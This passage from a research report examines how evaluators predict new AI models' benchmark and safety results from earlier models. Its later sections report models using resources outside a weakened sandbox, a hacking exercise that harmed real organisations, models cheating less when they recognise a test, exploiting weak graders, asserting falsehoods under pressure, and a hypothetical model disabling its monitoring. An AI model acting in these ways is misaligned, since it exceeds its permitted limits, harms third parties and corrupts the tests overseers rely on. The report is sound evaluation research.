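The Rasch model, the one-parameter form of item response theory, beat DKPS alone with ten or more probes. Combining DKPS, Rasch and the model's own rate gave the lowest error of any method that used probes, at every number of probes and under both judges. With five probes, the combination had an average error of 10.8 points, against 12.5 for Rasch alone. The text of the responses therefore contains some useful information that the marks do not. It is unclear how much the text would add to a stronger version of item response theory, because Helm and colleagues chose their probes at random and did not try the two-parameter model or adaptive questions.

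The same approach worked less well across different set-ups of one model. Helm and colleagues gave Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, 100 different system prompts (standing instructions that precede the user's message). Its attack success rate ranged from 22% to 80% across these prompts. The ensemble's detection score was 0.62 with 5 probes, 0.73 with 10 and 0.86 with 50. Because the system prompt alone can change the attack success rate this much, a forecast for a model without one, as in the main experiment, may not apply to a product built on that model.

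### How the weight moves to the model's own answers

The ensemble forecast is

forecast = α × (the model's own rate on the probes) + (1 − α) × (the forecast from DKPS)

Helm and colleagues chose α by cross-validation, repeatedly setting aside some of the training models and looking for the weight that gave the best predictions for them. The chosen α averaged 17% with one probe and 84% with fifty.

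The reason is the same as for shrinkage. If a model's true rate is 50%, the rate measured from its own probes has a standard error of 50 points with one probe and about 7 with fifty. More probes also help DKPS place the model, but they can't remove the real differences between the model and its neighbours. Suppose these differences leave the DKPS forecast with a typical error of 20 points, unrelated to the sampling error. The best weight on the measured rate is then 20² / (20² + 50²), or 14%, with one probe, and 20² / (20² + 7²), or 89%, with fifty.

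Like shrinkage, this weighting suits models that are typical of the population. If a model with a true rate of 60% responds like models that average 20%, the forecast will average about 27% with α at 17%, and about 54% with α at 84%. Errors for an unusual model are therefore largest when evaluators have the fewest probes, which is also when the method saves the most testing.

In the study of cached responses, Helm, Johnson and Priebe used a simpler rule that set α to the share of the benchmark's questions that the model had answered. This avoids fitting a weight but can rely on the neighbours for too long. With 16 questions from MATH, a set of mathematics problems, the rule's average error was 6.8 points, compared with 5.7 for a fixed weight of 80% on the model's own score.

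### Harmless probes

An evaluator may be able to predict how vulnerable a model is to jailbreaks without giving it harmful prompts. Helm and colleagues divided their jailbreak probes into 11 harmful categories and one harmless one, and built a separate DKPS from each. They then used each DKPS to predict a model's jailbreak success rate in every other category by averaging the rates of its five nearest neighbours. The median error with harmless probes was close to that of a harmful category in the middle of the ranking. Probes about adult content gave the best predictions, and probes about hacking gave the worst.

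However, these harmless prompts resembled the harmful ones in form or style, like those in OR-Bench-Hard, so they may work by measuring how strictly a model refuses requests. If so, they would help predict jailbreaks but not necessarily sabotage.

Helm and colleagues found further evidence that distance reflects something about safety when they transferred defences between models. Each defence was an example of a refusal placed before the user's prompt. They chose the best example for each of 23 models and tried it on others. On 30 models, a defence from the nearest neighbour lowered the attack success rate by 32.7 points, compared with 28.6 for one from a random model by the same provider. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, the gap was only 0.9 points. The defences also made models refuse more harmless requests, with compliance among the 23 falling from 73% to 41% under the keyword judge. Nearness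 may therefore be a better predictor of how readily an example makes a model refuse than of how well the model recognises harm.

### What random splits can show

Random splitting gives each of the 79 models the same chance of being in the test group, so the test models are exchangeable with the training models regardless of any trends across the collection. A trial could use GPT-4.1 to help predict GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was released years earlier. The results support predictions about another model drawn from the same mix of providers and dates, but they do not show how well the method predicts the next frontier model.

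The test is also easier because the training group often includes closely related models from the same provider as a test model. Five providers supplied 50 of the 82 models. If a provider has nine models in the data and one of them is in the test group, the chance that the training group includes none of the other eight is less than 1 in 7,000. None of the study's experiments, including those in the appendices, sets a harder test by leaving out a whole provider or all the models from a certain period. The 200 trials are also not independent, since they all reuse the same 79 models.

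The collection also has few models of some kinds. A cluster analysis put 67 of the 82 models in one group, 12 in another and three in the last. The group of three, which includes Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had unusually low attack success rates and a distinctive way of refusing. A model in that group has at most two neighbours from the same group, so an average of five neighbours must include at least three from other groups and will probably make the model look less safe than it is. A new model with an unusually high attack success rate would probably look safer than it is. The newest OpenAI models in the collection are from the GPT-4.1 and o4-mini generation, so the collection has none of the GPT-5 releases that Williams and colleagues studied.

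### What the theory guarantees

Several theorems support DKPS, but most concern how accurately an evaluator can place a given list of models. *Consistent estimation of generative model representations in the data kernel perspective space* (2024) gives conditions under which coordinates estimated from samples converge to those that unlimited responses would give. Acharyya and colleagues bound the error for finite samples, with a bound that shrinks as the evaluator collects more responses but grows with the number of models. Neither result shows whether a new kind of model will behave like its neighbours.

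Helm, Johnson and Priebe go further and prove a result about prediction. With enough earlier models and responses, the score of a model's nearest neighbour becomes a better forecast than the model's own score on a subset of the questions. The proof rests on this inequality:

error ≤ γ × (2c + δ)

Here δ is the estimated distance to the nearest tested model, c is the largest error in any model's coordinates, and γ is the most the outcome can change per unit of true distance. Collecting more responses reduces c, but reducing δ requires a closer reference model.

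In the example with models A, B and C, suppose γ is 7 points and c is negligible. A forecast copied from a model 1 unit away can be wrong by at most 7 points, and one copied from a model 5 units away by at most 35.

The theorem assumes that a finite γ exists, so that models with similar responses always have similar scores. It also assumes that the population puts some probability on models arbitrarily close to any target, so that a large enough collection will eventually contain a near neighbour. Both assumptions can fail for a frontier model. If no earlier model was trained in a similar way, a larger collection of old models may not reduce δ. If the new model gives familiar answers to the probes but behaves differently on other requests, δ will be small and the γ estimated from earlier models will be too low.

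### Leaving out whole developers

Helm, Johnson and Priebe tested DKPS more strictly than the jailbreak study did, but on capabilities rather than safety. Using up to 95 models on four benchmarks, they removed all of one developer's models and predicted their scores from those of the other developers' models. The table gives the average errors, in percentage points, on two of the benchmarks, LegalBench (legal reasoning) and MATH.

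| Method | LegalBench, 4 questions | LegalBench, 64 questions | MATH, 4 questions | MATH, 64 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of other models | 9.3 | 9.3 | 23.4 | 23.4 |
| Model's own score | 19.6 | 4.8 | 16.7 | 3.9 |
| Rasch | 17.1 | 3.9 | 13.9 | 3.1 |
| DKPS | 6.8 | 3.4 | 10.5 | 7.0 |

DKPS still helped when the data included no other models from the same developer, so its predictions don't depend only on identifying the developer. But on MATH with 64 questions, its error was nearly twice that of using the model's own score. Accuracy also depended heavily on which earlier models were used. With random collections of only 20, the median error on MATH was 12.7 points and the worst was 42.7.

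These experiments required every model to have answered the same questions, which is rare in practice. In Every Eval Ever, a shared database of evaluation results, 59% of pairs of models have no benchmark in common. In *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses*, Helm, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) extend DKPS by comparing responses to similar questions as well as identical ones. They tested the extension on 93 models and 18 tasks, again excluding models from the target's developer and giving each model its own random questions. With one question per task, the extension had an average error of 13.7 points, compared with 17.1 for DKPS and 29.2 for the target's own score. With eight questions per task, the target's own score had an error of 9.2 points, lower than either method, and combining it with the extension reduced the error to 7.3.

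The extension would let evaluators use much more of the existing record, but Helm, Ghosh and colleagues tested it by removing data at random. They warn that real gaps depend on a model's developer, release date and expected performance. Leaving out one developer's models does not separate old models from new ones either. When Helm, Johnson and Priebe predicted the scores of an early Claude model, for example, the reference population could include Llama 3.3, which Meta released much later.

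## Testing the predictor on later models and other developers

A new frontier model comes out after every reference model, is often more capable than any of them, and may use a new training method. Random splits like those in the jailbreak study do not reproduce these conditions, but researchers can approximate those conditions by choosing which existing models to hold out.

| Models held out | What a good result supports |
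|---|---|
| A random share of the collection | Predictions for another model from the same mix of developers and dates |
| Every model from one developer | Predictions for a developer with no models in the reference population |
| Every model released after a cut-off date | Predictions for the next releases, if models keep changing at about the same rate |
| Every model of one class, such as those trained to reason at length before answering | Predictions for a model of a new kind |

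Researchers call a test that holds out later models a back-test. A predictor that passes one kind of test may still fail another. For example, if an evaluator predicts GPT-5.1's behavior from all earlier releases, those releases include GPT-5, so the result is little evidence of how well the predictor would work on an unfamiliar developer's models. New classes of model are rare, so even a predictor that works on one has passed that kind of test only once.

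Most of the evidence from the harder tests concerns capability, such as scores on mathematics or coding problems, rather than safety. Developers can also change how readily a model refuses requests from one release to the next, so the errors reported for capability predictions may understate the errors for safety outcomes.

### How answers leak into a test

A test makes a predictor look more accurate than it is if information about the answers leaks into the test. The simplest source of leakage is a near-duplicate. If a collection lists one model twice, at medium and high reasoning effort, a predictor can do well on one entry by copying the other.

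Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) took care to avoid this in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*. They gathered public scores for 188 models on 316 benchmarks, then kept one setting per model and one version of each benchmark. Dropping models and benchmarks with few scores left 84 models and 133 benchmarks, with 2,604 of the 11,172 possible scores available. About four in five scores came from the developers' own materials.

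Hindsight is harder to remove. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found five benchmarks that predicted the rest of a model's scores with a median error of 3.93 points. They chose the five by testing every candidate on the same scores they used to measure the error, and they warn that the figure does not show how well the set would work on new models.

A language model used as the predictor may also have memorized the answers. Zeng and Papailiopoulos gave GPT-5.5 the scores of five similar models and asked it to predict a hidden score. Its median error was 3.50 points with the real names of the models and benchmarks, and 4.70 points without them. The names may have let it recall published results, which would not exist for an unreleased model.

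### Predicting 27 later models

BenchPress, the predictor that Zeng and Papailiopoulos built, fills in the missing scores in the table. It converts percentage scores to the logit scale, adjusts each benchmark to have the same mean and spread, and predicts the score of model m on benchmark b as

x̂(m, b) = μ + αₘ + βᵦ + uₘ · vᵦ

Here μ is the overall average, αₘ is how far the model tends to score above or below it, and βᵦ is the same for the benchmark. The last term accounts for different models doing well on different kinds of tests. It multiplies each of two numbers for the model by the corresponding number for the benchmark, then adds the two products. BenchPress then converts the prediction back to the original scale.

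Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose two factors because adding more raised the error on hidden scores. In the filled-in table, the first factor tracks general capability, and the second separates long-context and coding tests from web search and competition mathematics. A benchmark listed only as "Safety" is among the five with the weakest link to the first factor.

In subsets of the table with no missing scores, two factors explained 91 to 98% of the variation. This is weaker evidence than it looks because the subsets were small. The subset with the most benchmarks had 13 but covered only six models, and after centring, six models can vary in at most five directions.

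BenchPress had a median error of 4.6 points when a random half of each model's scores was hidden. For the back-test, Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose 27 models released between DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.1, each with more than 20 known scores. They predicted each model's scores from a few of its other scores, chosen at random, and the scores of the 23 to 59 reference models released before it. The median error was 9.20 points with one of the new model's own scores revealed, 4.83 with five and 2.57 with ten.

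The last of these figures is too favourable, because Zeng and Papailiopoulos count every revealed score as a prediction with zero error. Grok 3 Beta, for example, has 21 known scores. Once ten are revealed, ten of its 21 errors are zero, so the median, which is the 11th smallest, is the smallest error among the 11 scores that BenchPress had to predict (0.5 points).

The results for individual models suggest that this effect is large. With one score revealed, the median error is about 9 points for both the ten models with fewer than 30 known scores and the nine with more than 40. With ten revealed, it falls to 1.4 points for the first group but only to 4.2 for the second. Much of the improvement from 4.83 to 2.57 therefore comes from the scoring rule. In the second group, a typical hidden score was still off by more than 4 points.

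The back-test also involves some hindsight, because Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose BenchPress's settings using the full table, which includes the 27 target models. This probably matters less than the scoring rule, since a separate check that predicted newer models from older ones also favoured two factors.

### When BenchPress can be trusted

Some models were about 40 times harder to predict than others. Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested nine possible reasons and found clear evidence for five. A model was easier to predict if it was a reasoning model, had high scores, had many known scores, or had scores that correlated at 0.95 or more with those of at least one other model. Predictions were also better when the reference models were more recent. With three scores revealed, the newest third of the models was easier to predict from the middle third than from the oldest.

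High-scoring models were easier to predict, but that test left other high-scoring models in the data, including later ones. The result may not extend to a model stronger than all its predecessors, because the data would contain no models as strong.

Scores on a benchmark were harder to predict when they varied widely between models. They were easier to predict when many models had taken the benchmark or when its scores correlated closely with those on another benchmark. Removing all other benchmarks on the same subject made no detectable difference.

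Zeng and Papailiopoulos estimated how far off each prediction was likely to be, using several of these factors and how much the results of different prediction methods varied for the same score. The median actual error was 4.6 points across all predictions in the random hold-out, but 1.83 points for the fifth with the lowest estimated errors.

The same error estimates set the width of a conformal interval. Suppose the estimated error for a score is 4 points, and 90% of the errors in the calibration set were less than three times their estimates. The 90% interval is then the prediction plus or minus 12 points. In practice, the 90% intervals were about 27 points wide in total, and the 95% intervals about 35. The range of plausible scores for any one benchmark can therefore be wide even when the median error is below 5 points.

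In a further check on 23 benchmarks, the 80% intervals contained the true score almost exactly 80% of the time. They narrowed from 32 to 23 points as the number of known scores on the benchmark rose from 5 to 20. But calibration was tested on scores hidden at random, not on later models. The result therefore supports the 80% coverage for other missing scores in the same table, but doesn't establish whether intervals for a new frontier model would be as reliable.

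Zeng and Papailiopoulos acknowledge that BenchPress cannot reliably predict a model whose pattern of capabilities is unlike that of any model in the table. They suggest using published facts about the new model, such as its size, architecture and training data, to find the most similar models before any scores are available. They also warn that two factors may not be enough for future releases.

### Predicting another developer's models

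BenchPress did not depend heavily on having other models from the same developer. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos removed those models, the change in error did not meet their significance threshold of p < 0.01. It came close on one of their two measures (p = 0.011), so a modest effect is possible. The test kept later models from other developers in the data.

Amin (2026), in *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, tested a much simpler predictor by leaving out one developer at a time. The data were 34 models from ten developers, with scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Across all 34 models, the best straight line was

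GPQA score = 0.513 × SWE-bench score + 46.4

For each of the four developers with enough models, Amin refitted the line without that developer's models and used it to predict those models' GPQA scores. The average error was 6.5 points for OpenAI, 7.3 for Google, 10.6 for DeepSeek and 12.4 for Anthropic. The mean of these four errors was 9.2 points.

Amin does not compare this with guessing the average GPQA score for every model. The reported fit implies that GPQA scores have a standard deviation of about 12 points, so guessing the average would typically miss by 9 or 10. Knowing a model's coding score therefore seems to have added little for an unfamiliar developer. This is a limit of a predictor with a single input, and other developers' models can still be useful references. In the work of Helm, Johnson and Priebe, for example, comparing models' responses still gave useful predictions after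 they removed all of one developer's models.

Amin also reports that five models released after the data were collected fell within the 95% prediction interval. That interval extends 16.2 points either side of the line, so scores can easily fall within it. For Claude Opus 4.7, the line predicts a GPQA score of 91.3, so the interval runs from about 75 to past the maximum score of 100. The actual score was 94.2.

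A model's settings can matter almost as much as its developer. When GPT-5.4 ran with more computation per answer, its position relative to Amin's line moved by 7.8 points, although its weights had not changed. An evaluator who compares models run at different settings could mistake such a shift for a difference between developers.

### Forecasts that have come due

Hindsight can bias a back-test through the choice of method, models or benchmarks. A forecast published before the models exist avoids this. Ruan and colleagues' observational scaling laws passed a short-range test of this kind on models released in the months after the laws were published.

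In February 2025, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues made longer-range forecasts with the evaluation group Apollo Research in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*. They predicted the best score any model would reach by a given date, not the score of a particular model. They first fitted a straight line to the leading models' Elo ratings over time, then fitted an S-shaped curve relating Elo rating to benchmark score. The ratings come from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and pick the better one.

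They chose this method partly because of a back-test on 38 models. They divided the models into four groups by release date and predicted each group after the first from all the earlier ones. The typical error for leading models was 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 when they predicted scores directly from release dates. A different measure of general capability had a slightly lower error, 8.2 points, but was not available for many frontier models.

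Pimpale and colleagues forecast that the best agents would solve 87% of SWE-bench Verified in January 2026. The highest score in Amin's collection, which runs to March 2026 and consists mainly of developers' own results, is about 81%. The forecast was therefore about 6 points too high by this measure, which is well within the range of errors in the back-test. The actual error could be smaller, because other teams sometimes score higher than the developer with the same model by writing better software around it.

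They made a separate forecast of 54% for agents using their own simple software. Developers' results are not a fair test of this forecast because developers use better software. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems with the simple software and 49% in its developer's own test, a difference of 16 points. But the 81% result is 27 points above the forecast, so the forecast was too low unless the advantage of better software has grown a lot.

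Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too cautious, because they had fitted them almost entirely to models from before the spread of reasoning models. The forecast for the best agents instead overestimated their performance. A trend across the whole frontier can apparently continue after developers change how they train models, at least for a year and on one benchmark, even when predictions for individual models of the new kind are wrong.

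They forecast that a model would reach 90% on SWE-bench Verified in March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. The central date was a little early for the models in Amin's data, where Claude Opus 4.7 reached 87.6% in April 2026, but the interval allowed for a later date.

Pimpale and colleagues also forecast scores for January 2026 on two other tests. They expected 55 to 66% on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges, and 0.73 on RE-Bench, which compares agents with human experts at machine-learning research. Amin's data cover neither test, so they can't be used to check these forecasts. Pimpale and colleagues also predicted that agents would match the experts on RE-Bench in December 2026, with an interval from August 2025 to May 2033. The interval reflects the real uncertainty, but at nearly eight years it is too wide to help evaluators much with planning.

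### Stronger than every reference model

Frontier models are often stronger than all their predecessors. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) tested how this affects methods that estimate a model's full benchmark score from a small sample of questions. The study compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, with at least 84 models on each, and gave each method a target model's answers to at most 50 questions.

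When the models were split at random, nearly every method predicted the target model's full score more accurately than its plain average on the sampled questions did. One of the best and simplest methods drew questions at random and used a regression fitted on the reference models to predict the full score from the answers. It reduced the average error by 37%.

Zhang and colleagues then used the weaker models as references and the top-scoring ones as targets. Most of the methods no longer beat the plain average. On ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, they limited the references to models with less than 80% accuracy. The regression still helped with targets below 80%, but was much less accurate for stronger models.

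The regression carries the same risk as shrinkage. If no reference model has a true score above 80%, one that gets 45 of 50 sampled questions right has probably been lucky, so the fitted regression lowers its estimate from 90% to nearer 80%. The same adjustment makes the estimate worse for a new model whose true score is 90%.

Zhang and colleagues had more success with a method that uses the reference models only to correct for an unusually easy or hard sample. Suppose the new model gets 60% of the sampled questions right. A regression on the reference models' answers predicts a score of 58% on those questions and 55% on the rest. The sample was apparently about 3 points too easy, so the estimate falls to about 57%. As the sample grows, this estimate approaches the true score even if the regression is poor. The method beat the plain average in both the random and the stronger-model tests,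 but the gains were modest and shrank as the target models outperformed the reference models by wider margins.

The gain is modest because the correction can reduce the variance of the estimate by a fraction of at most about ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the predicted and actual answers. A correlation of 0.5 would reduce the variance by at most about a quarter and the standard error by about 13%.

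This test is harder than a back-test in one way, because Zhang and colleagues chose the target models by the same scores the methods had to predict. Newly released models are not always the strongest, though frontier models usually are.

### A different kind of model

A new model can also differ from its predecessors in both how it works and how well it performs. In *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), researchers from LASR Labs, UK AISI and other groups ran a back-test that separates these two differences. They wanted to know whether evaluators could still measure a model's capability from a benchmark that had become too easy.

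They grouped models by the half-year of their release and used each group of seven or eight as references for the next group of eight, the targets. They counted a question as too easy if the three most capable reference models had all answered it correctly. The predictors saw only correct solutions to these easy questions and had to predict each target's θ, the trait in item response theory, as measured on the remaining, harder questions. The baseline assigned every target the average θ of the references.

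The best method was pairwise judging, in which a language model read two correct solutions to the same problem and decided which came from the more capable model. Comparisons between reference models of known capability provided the conversion from these verdicts to differences in θ, and comparisons with the target then gave an estimate of the target's θ. Across 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, the mean squared error was 0.26, compared with 1.37 for the baseline. The typical error therefore fell from about 1.2 units of θ to 0.5.

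The advantage was clearest in coding and cybersecurity, but was not statistically significant in mathematics or science. It also shrank when the definition of an easy question was stricter. When the researchers kept only questions that every reference and target model had solved, pairwise judging had about half the baseline's error, rather than a fifth of it.

The error of pairwise judging did not rise detectably in any of the four subjects as targets became stronger relative to the best reference model, while the errors of all the other methods rose. With only 16 targets, the test could have missed a small rise. Removing strong reference models still hurt predictions more than removing weak ones.

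The method predicted mathematical ability poorly for the first widely available reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering. Their arrival in early 2025 brought a sharp rise in mathematical ability. With references from late 2024, the squared error in mathematics was 0.24 for the three target models that were not reasoning models and 6.20 for the five that were. The method underestimated all five, by 2.1 to 3.0 units. Across all eight models, it did worse than the baseline.

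An error of 2.5 units is large enough that, on a question with a discrimination of 1 and no chance of guessing correctly, a model predicted to succeed half the time would actually succeed 92% of the time. An evaluator using the method to check whether a model had reached a dangerous level of skill could have wrongly concluded that it had not.

The unfamiliar length of the solutions was only part of the problem. When the researchers removed the chains of thought, the error for the reasoning models fell to 3.37, which was still far above that of the other models. The fall was not statistically significant. The judge, a model from late 2024, may also have contributed. Averaging the verdicts of three such judges reduced the error for the whole group from 3.97 to 2.75. A simpler method that relied on features such as the length of the text did much worse, with a mean squared error of 578.

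By the next half-year, the reference models included reasoning models, and the error of pairwise judging in mathematics fell to 0.27. The method had needed examples of reasoning models, which someone evaluating the first reasoning model would not have.

Another experiment suggests that predictions suffer more when the target models are dissimilar to the reference models than when they are stronger. The researchers used science questions to predict results for models released before and after the references. The squared error was 0.14 for models one half-year away and 0.59 for those two half-years away, and whether the targets were older or newer made no detectable difference. The method failed over longer gaps. With references from 2023, the error for models from early 2026 was 10.39.

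A few direct measurements of a new model can limit prediction error. In the BenchPress back-test, DeepSeek-R1, an early reasoning model, had a median error of 7.2 points after five of its scores were revealed. That was the second-highest of the 27 models, but not far above the overall median of 4.8. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI had released a reasoning model some months earlier, and the references may have included it. BenchPress also had the advantage of using some of DeepSeek-R1's actual scores, whereas pairwise judging used only its correct answers to easy questions.

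## Why a new frontier model's safety may not follow the earlier pattern

Pairwise judging failed on the first reasoning models because there were no earlier reasoning models to compare them with. Safety predictions can fail for the same reason, and also for reasons that matter less for capability predictions. For example, developers retrain their models after bad safety results, and a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in ordinary use.

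### Developers respond to earlier results

A sandbox is a sealed computing environment in which an agent is supposed to do all its work. Anthropic deliberately weakened one and counted the scenarios in which its Claude models used files or credentials from outside it. Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3%, and Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Kovacs (2026) also reports the improvement in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*.

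Before the release of Mythos 5.2, evaluators could have defended very different forecasts for it. An evaluator who expected it to match Mythos 5, because of the shared name, would have predicted 39%. One who expected it to match Opus 5.5, the more recent model, would have predicted 3.3%, which is almost exactly right. One who expected the improvement from Mythos 5 to Opus 5.5 to repeat on the logit scale would have predicted 0.2%, about a seventeenth of the actual rate. Assuming no change from Opus 5.5 was the most accurate approach here, but assuming no change from Mythos 5 to Opus 5.5 would have produced an error of 36 points.

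Exchangeability fails if developers react to results like these. Shrinkage depends on the outcomes of two models not being negatively correlated, which is guaranteed in an exchangeable population of unlimited size. A high failure rate in one model is then never a reason to expect a low rate in another. But a developer that sees a failure rate of 39% has a strong reason to retrain, and the next model's rate may be low because the last one was high.

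OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It attributes the improvement to new training techniques. If the training included attacks similar to those in the test, the model may have improved less against other attacks.

Rates of unwanted behavior can also rise in a new model. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It more often followed system prompt instructions to assert things it knew to be false. A forecast based on the general improvement of Claude models would have missed this.

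An evaluator could reduce these errors by recording whether the developer of each earlier model had trained against the behaviour being predicted. The evaluator could then use the developer's intentions as one of the predictors. However, developers would have to disclose them, and the record would still contain few cases for any one behaviour.

### Abilities that cross a threshold

UK AISI tests models' hacking ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for a model to break into. Its hardest range so far is Zero Energy. AISI reports in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run. GPT-6 Astra completed 11 runs and GPT-6.2 Astra completed 12, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). The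 median successful run cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

UK AISI had spent five months building the range with a security firm, and its chief executive had expected it to last much longer. Unlike earlier ranges, this one had no planted weakness. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which UK AISI had not seen on its ranges before. However, the test had no active defenders, OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off, and a set-up error gave the models extra access at the start. The result therefore does not show how often the public versions could break into a defended company.

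A pass/fail score can hide a model's progress toward a threshold. The Last Ones, an easier cyber range, has 32 steps, which UK AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. According to AISI, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range in April 2026, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and averaging 22 steps across all ten.

Suppose a model has the same chance p of completing each of an attack's 32 steps, independently of the others. Its chance of completing the whole attack is p³², which is below 0.1% if p is 80% and about 3% if p is 90%. An evaluator who ran ten attempts at either level would probably see no successes. If p then reaches 99%, the chance of completing the attack rises to 72%. Counting the steps completed in each attempt would have shown the model improving even while it had no full successes.

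Graded results for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra fit this picture. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that success rates on tests against real software and hardware rose from 14% for Sol to 63% for Astra on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. These are large gains, but the older model already had some of the ability. Neither model solved a challenge in the hardest category, "elite", and the scores don't show how close either came.

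A threshold in ability can change the rate of harm even if the model's tendencies stay the same. In Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which covers Claude Mythos Preview, the company separates the two parts:

chance of harm = chance that the model attempts it × chance that the attempt succeeds

If a model tries to disable its monitoring in one task out of 10,000 and always fails, evaluators will record no successes. A successor that tries equally often but always succeeds will disable its monitoring in one task out of 10,000. Evaluators could have anticipated this by counting the earlier model's failed attempts, but there may have been none to count, because a model may never attempt something it has no realistic way of doing.

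### When models recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is, or may be, under test. In tests by UK AISI, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Considering the possibility need not change what a model does. But if it does, the measured failure rate is a mixture:

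measured rate = a × r₁ + (1 − a) × r₀

Here a is the share of test cases that the model recognises as tests, r₁ is its failure rate in those cases, and r₀ is its failure rate in the rest. If the model rarely suspects a test in ordinary use, r₀ is the rate that matters to the public.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the cases it recognises as tests (r₁) and 10% of the cases it doesn't (r₀). If it recognises 30% of test cases, its measured rate is 7.3%, and its rate in ordinary use is 10%, about 1.4 times as high. The next model has the same r₁ and r₀ but recognises 95% of test cases, so its measured rate is about 1.5%. An evaluator who multiplies this by the earlier model's ratio of 1.4 will forecast a rate of 2% in ordinary use, although the true rate is still 10%. The forecast is wrong because the relationship between the measured rate and the rate in ordinary use has changed, which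 is an example of concept shift.

peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, found a change like this between two neighbouring releases. Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 but with stricter safeguards, as Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, explains. The experiment used a honeypot, a task designed to tempt a model into cheating, and compared runs with and without an opening line that described the task as part of a test of agent behaviour.

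| Model | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

With the line, the cheating rate fell from 53% to 7% between the two releases, but without it the rate fell only from 57% to 34%. If an evaluator had seen only the 7% and known that the line made almost no difference in Fable 5.1, they would have expected a rate of about 7.5% without the line, but the actual rate was four and a half times as high.

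peralice calls the work tentative, since it took a couple of days and the comparison covers a single honeypot. Other observations in the same post point the same way, though. On peralice's wider set of honeypots, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%. Yet Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary coding task with a flawed scoring system, and peralice's impression was that it exploited weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 did. The improvement may therefore have been largely limited to situations that looked like tests.

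Anthropic has tried to measure the effect inside its models. Investigators used tools that read a model's internal activity, and a judge scored how strongly the readings linked recognition of a test to a particular choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 showed such a link, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic does not estimate how much the choices changed, or whether they became better or worse. Anthropic has published something close to the formula's *a* but not the difference between *r*₁ and *r*₀, and a forecast needs both.

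Experiments on models' written reasoning suggest that recognising a test can itself change a model's behaviour. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that covert misbehaviour became more common when researchers removed reasoning about being tested, and less common when they inserted it. The effects were clear but partial, and the speaker suggests that deleting the written reasoning may not remove everything behind it.

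Believing that a situation is a test does not always make a model behave better. In July 2026, UK AISI gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in a simulated network, with access to the real internet and with its cyber safeguards off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the exercise in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that the attack would harm real people.

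Newer models behaved better. Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether improved training or evaluation awareness explains this, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Better training would probably make the models safer in ordinary use too, but greater awareness of being evaluated might lower only the rate of bad behavior measured in tests. Either or both could also explain the fall from 39% to about 3% in the sandbox tests.

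### From single agents to teams

A model's safety record also depends on how people used it. Anthropic describes Mythos Preview as working more autonomously than any of its earlier models, so the records of those models come mostly from use under closer supervision. Customers may also run several copies of a new model together, while the earlier records may include only tests of single agents.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan et al., 2026) examines why teams of agents can act less safely than a single agent. On software and consulting tasks, much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams checked less often and were more likely to ignore problems or leave them to others.

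A forecast based on single agents can be wrong by a large factor if agents in a team rely on each other to catch errors. Suppose an agent working alone catches a dangerous error 80% of the time. If five agents each kept that rate and checked independently, they would all miss the error only 0.03% of the time. But if each catches it only 20% of the time because it relies on the others, they would all miss it 33% of the time, compared with 20% for the single agent.

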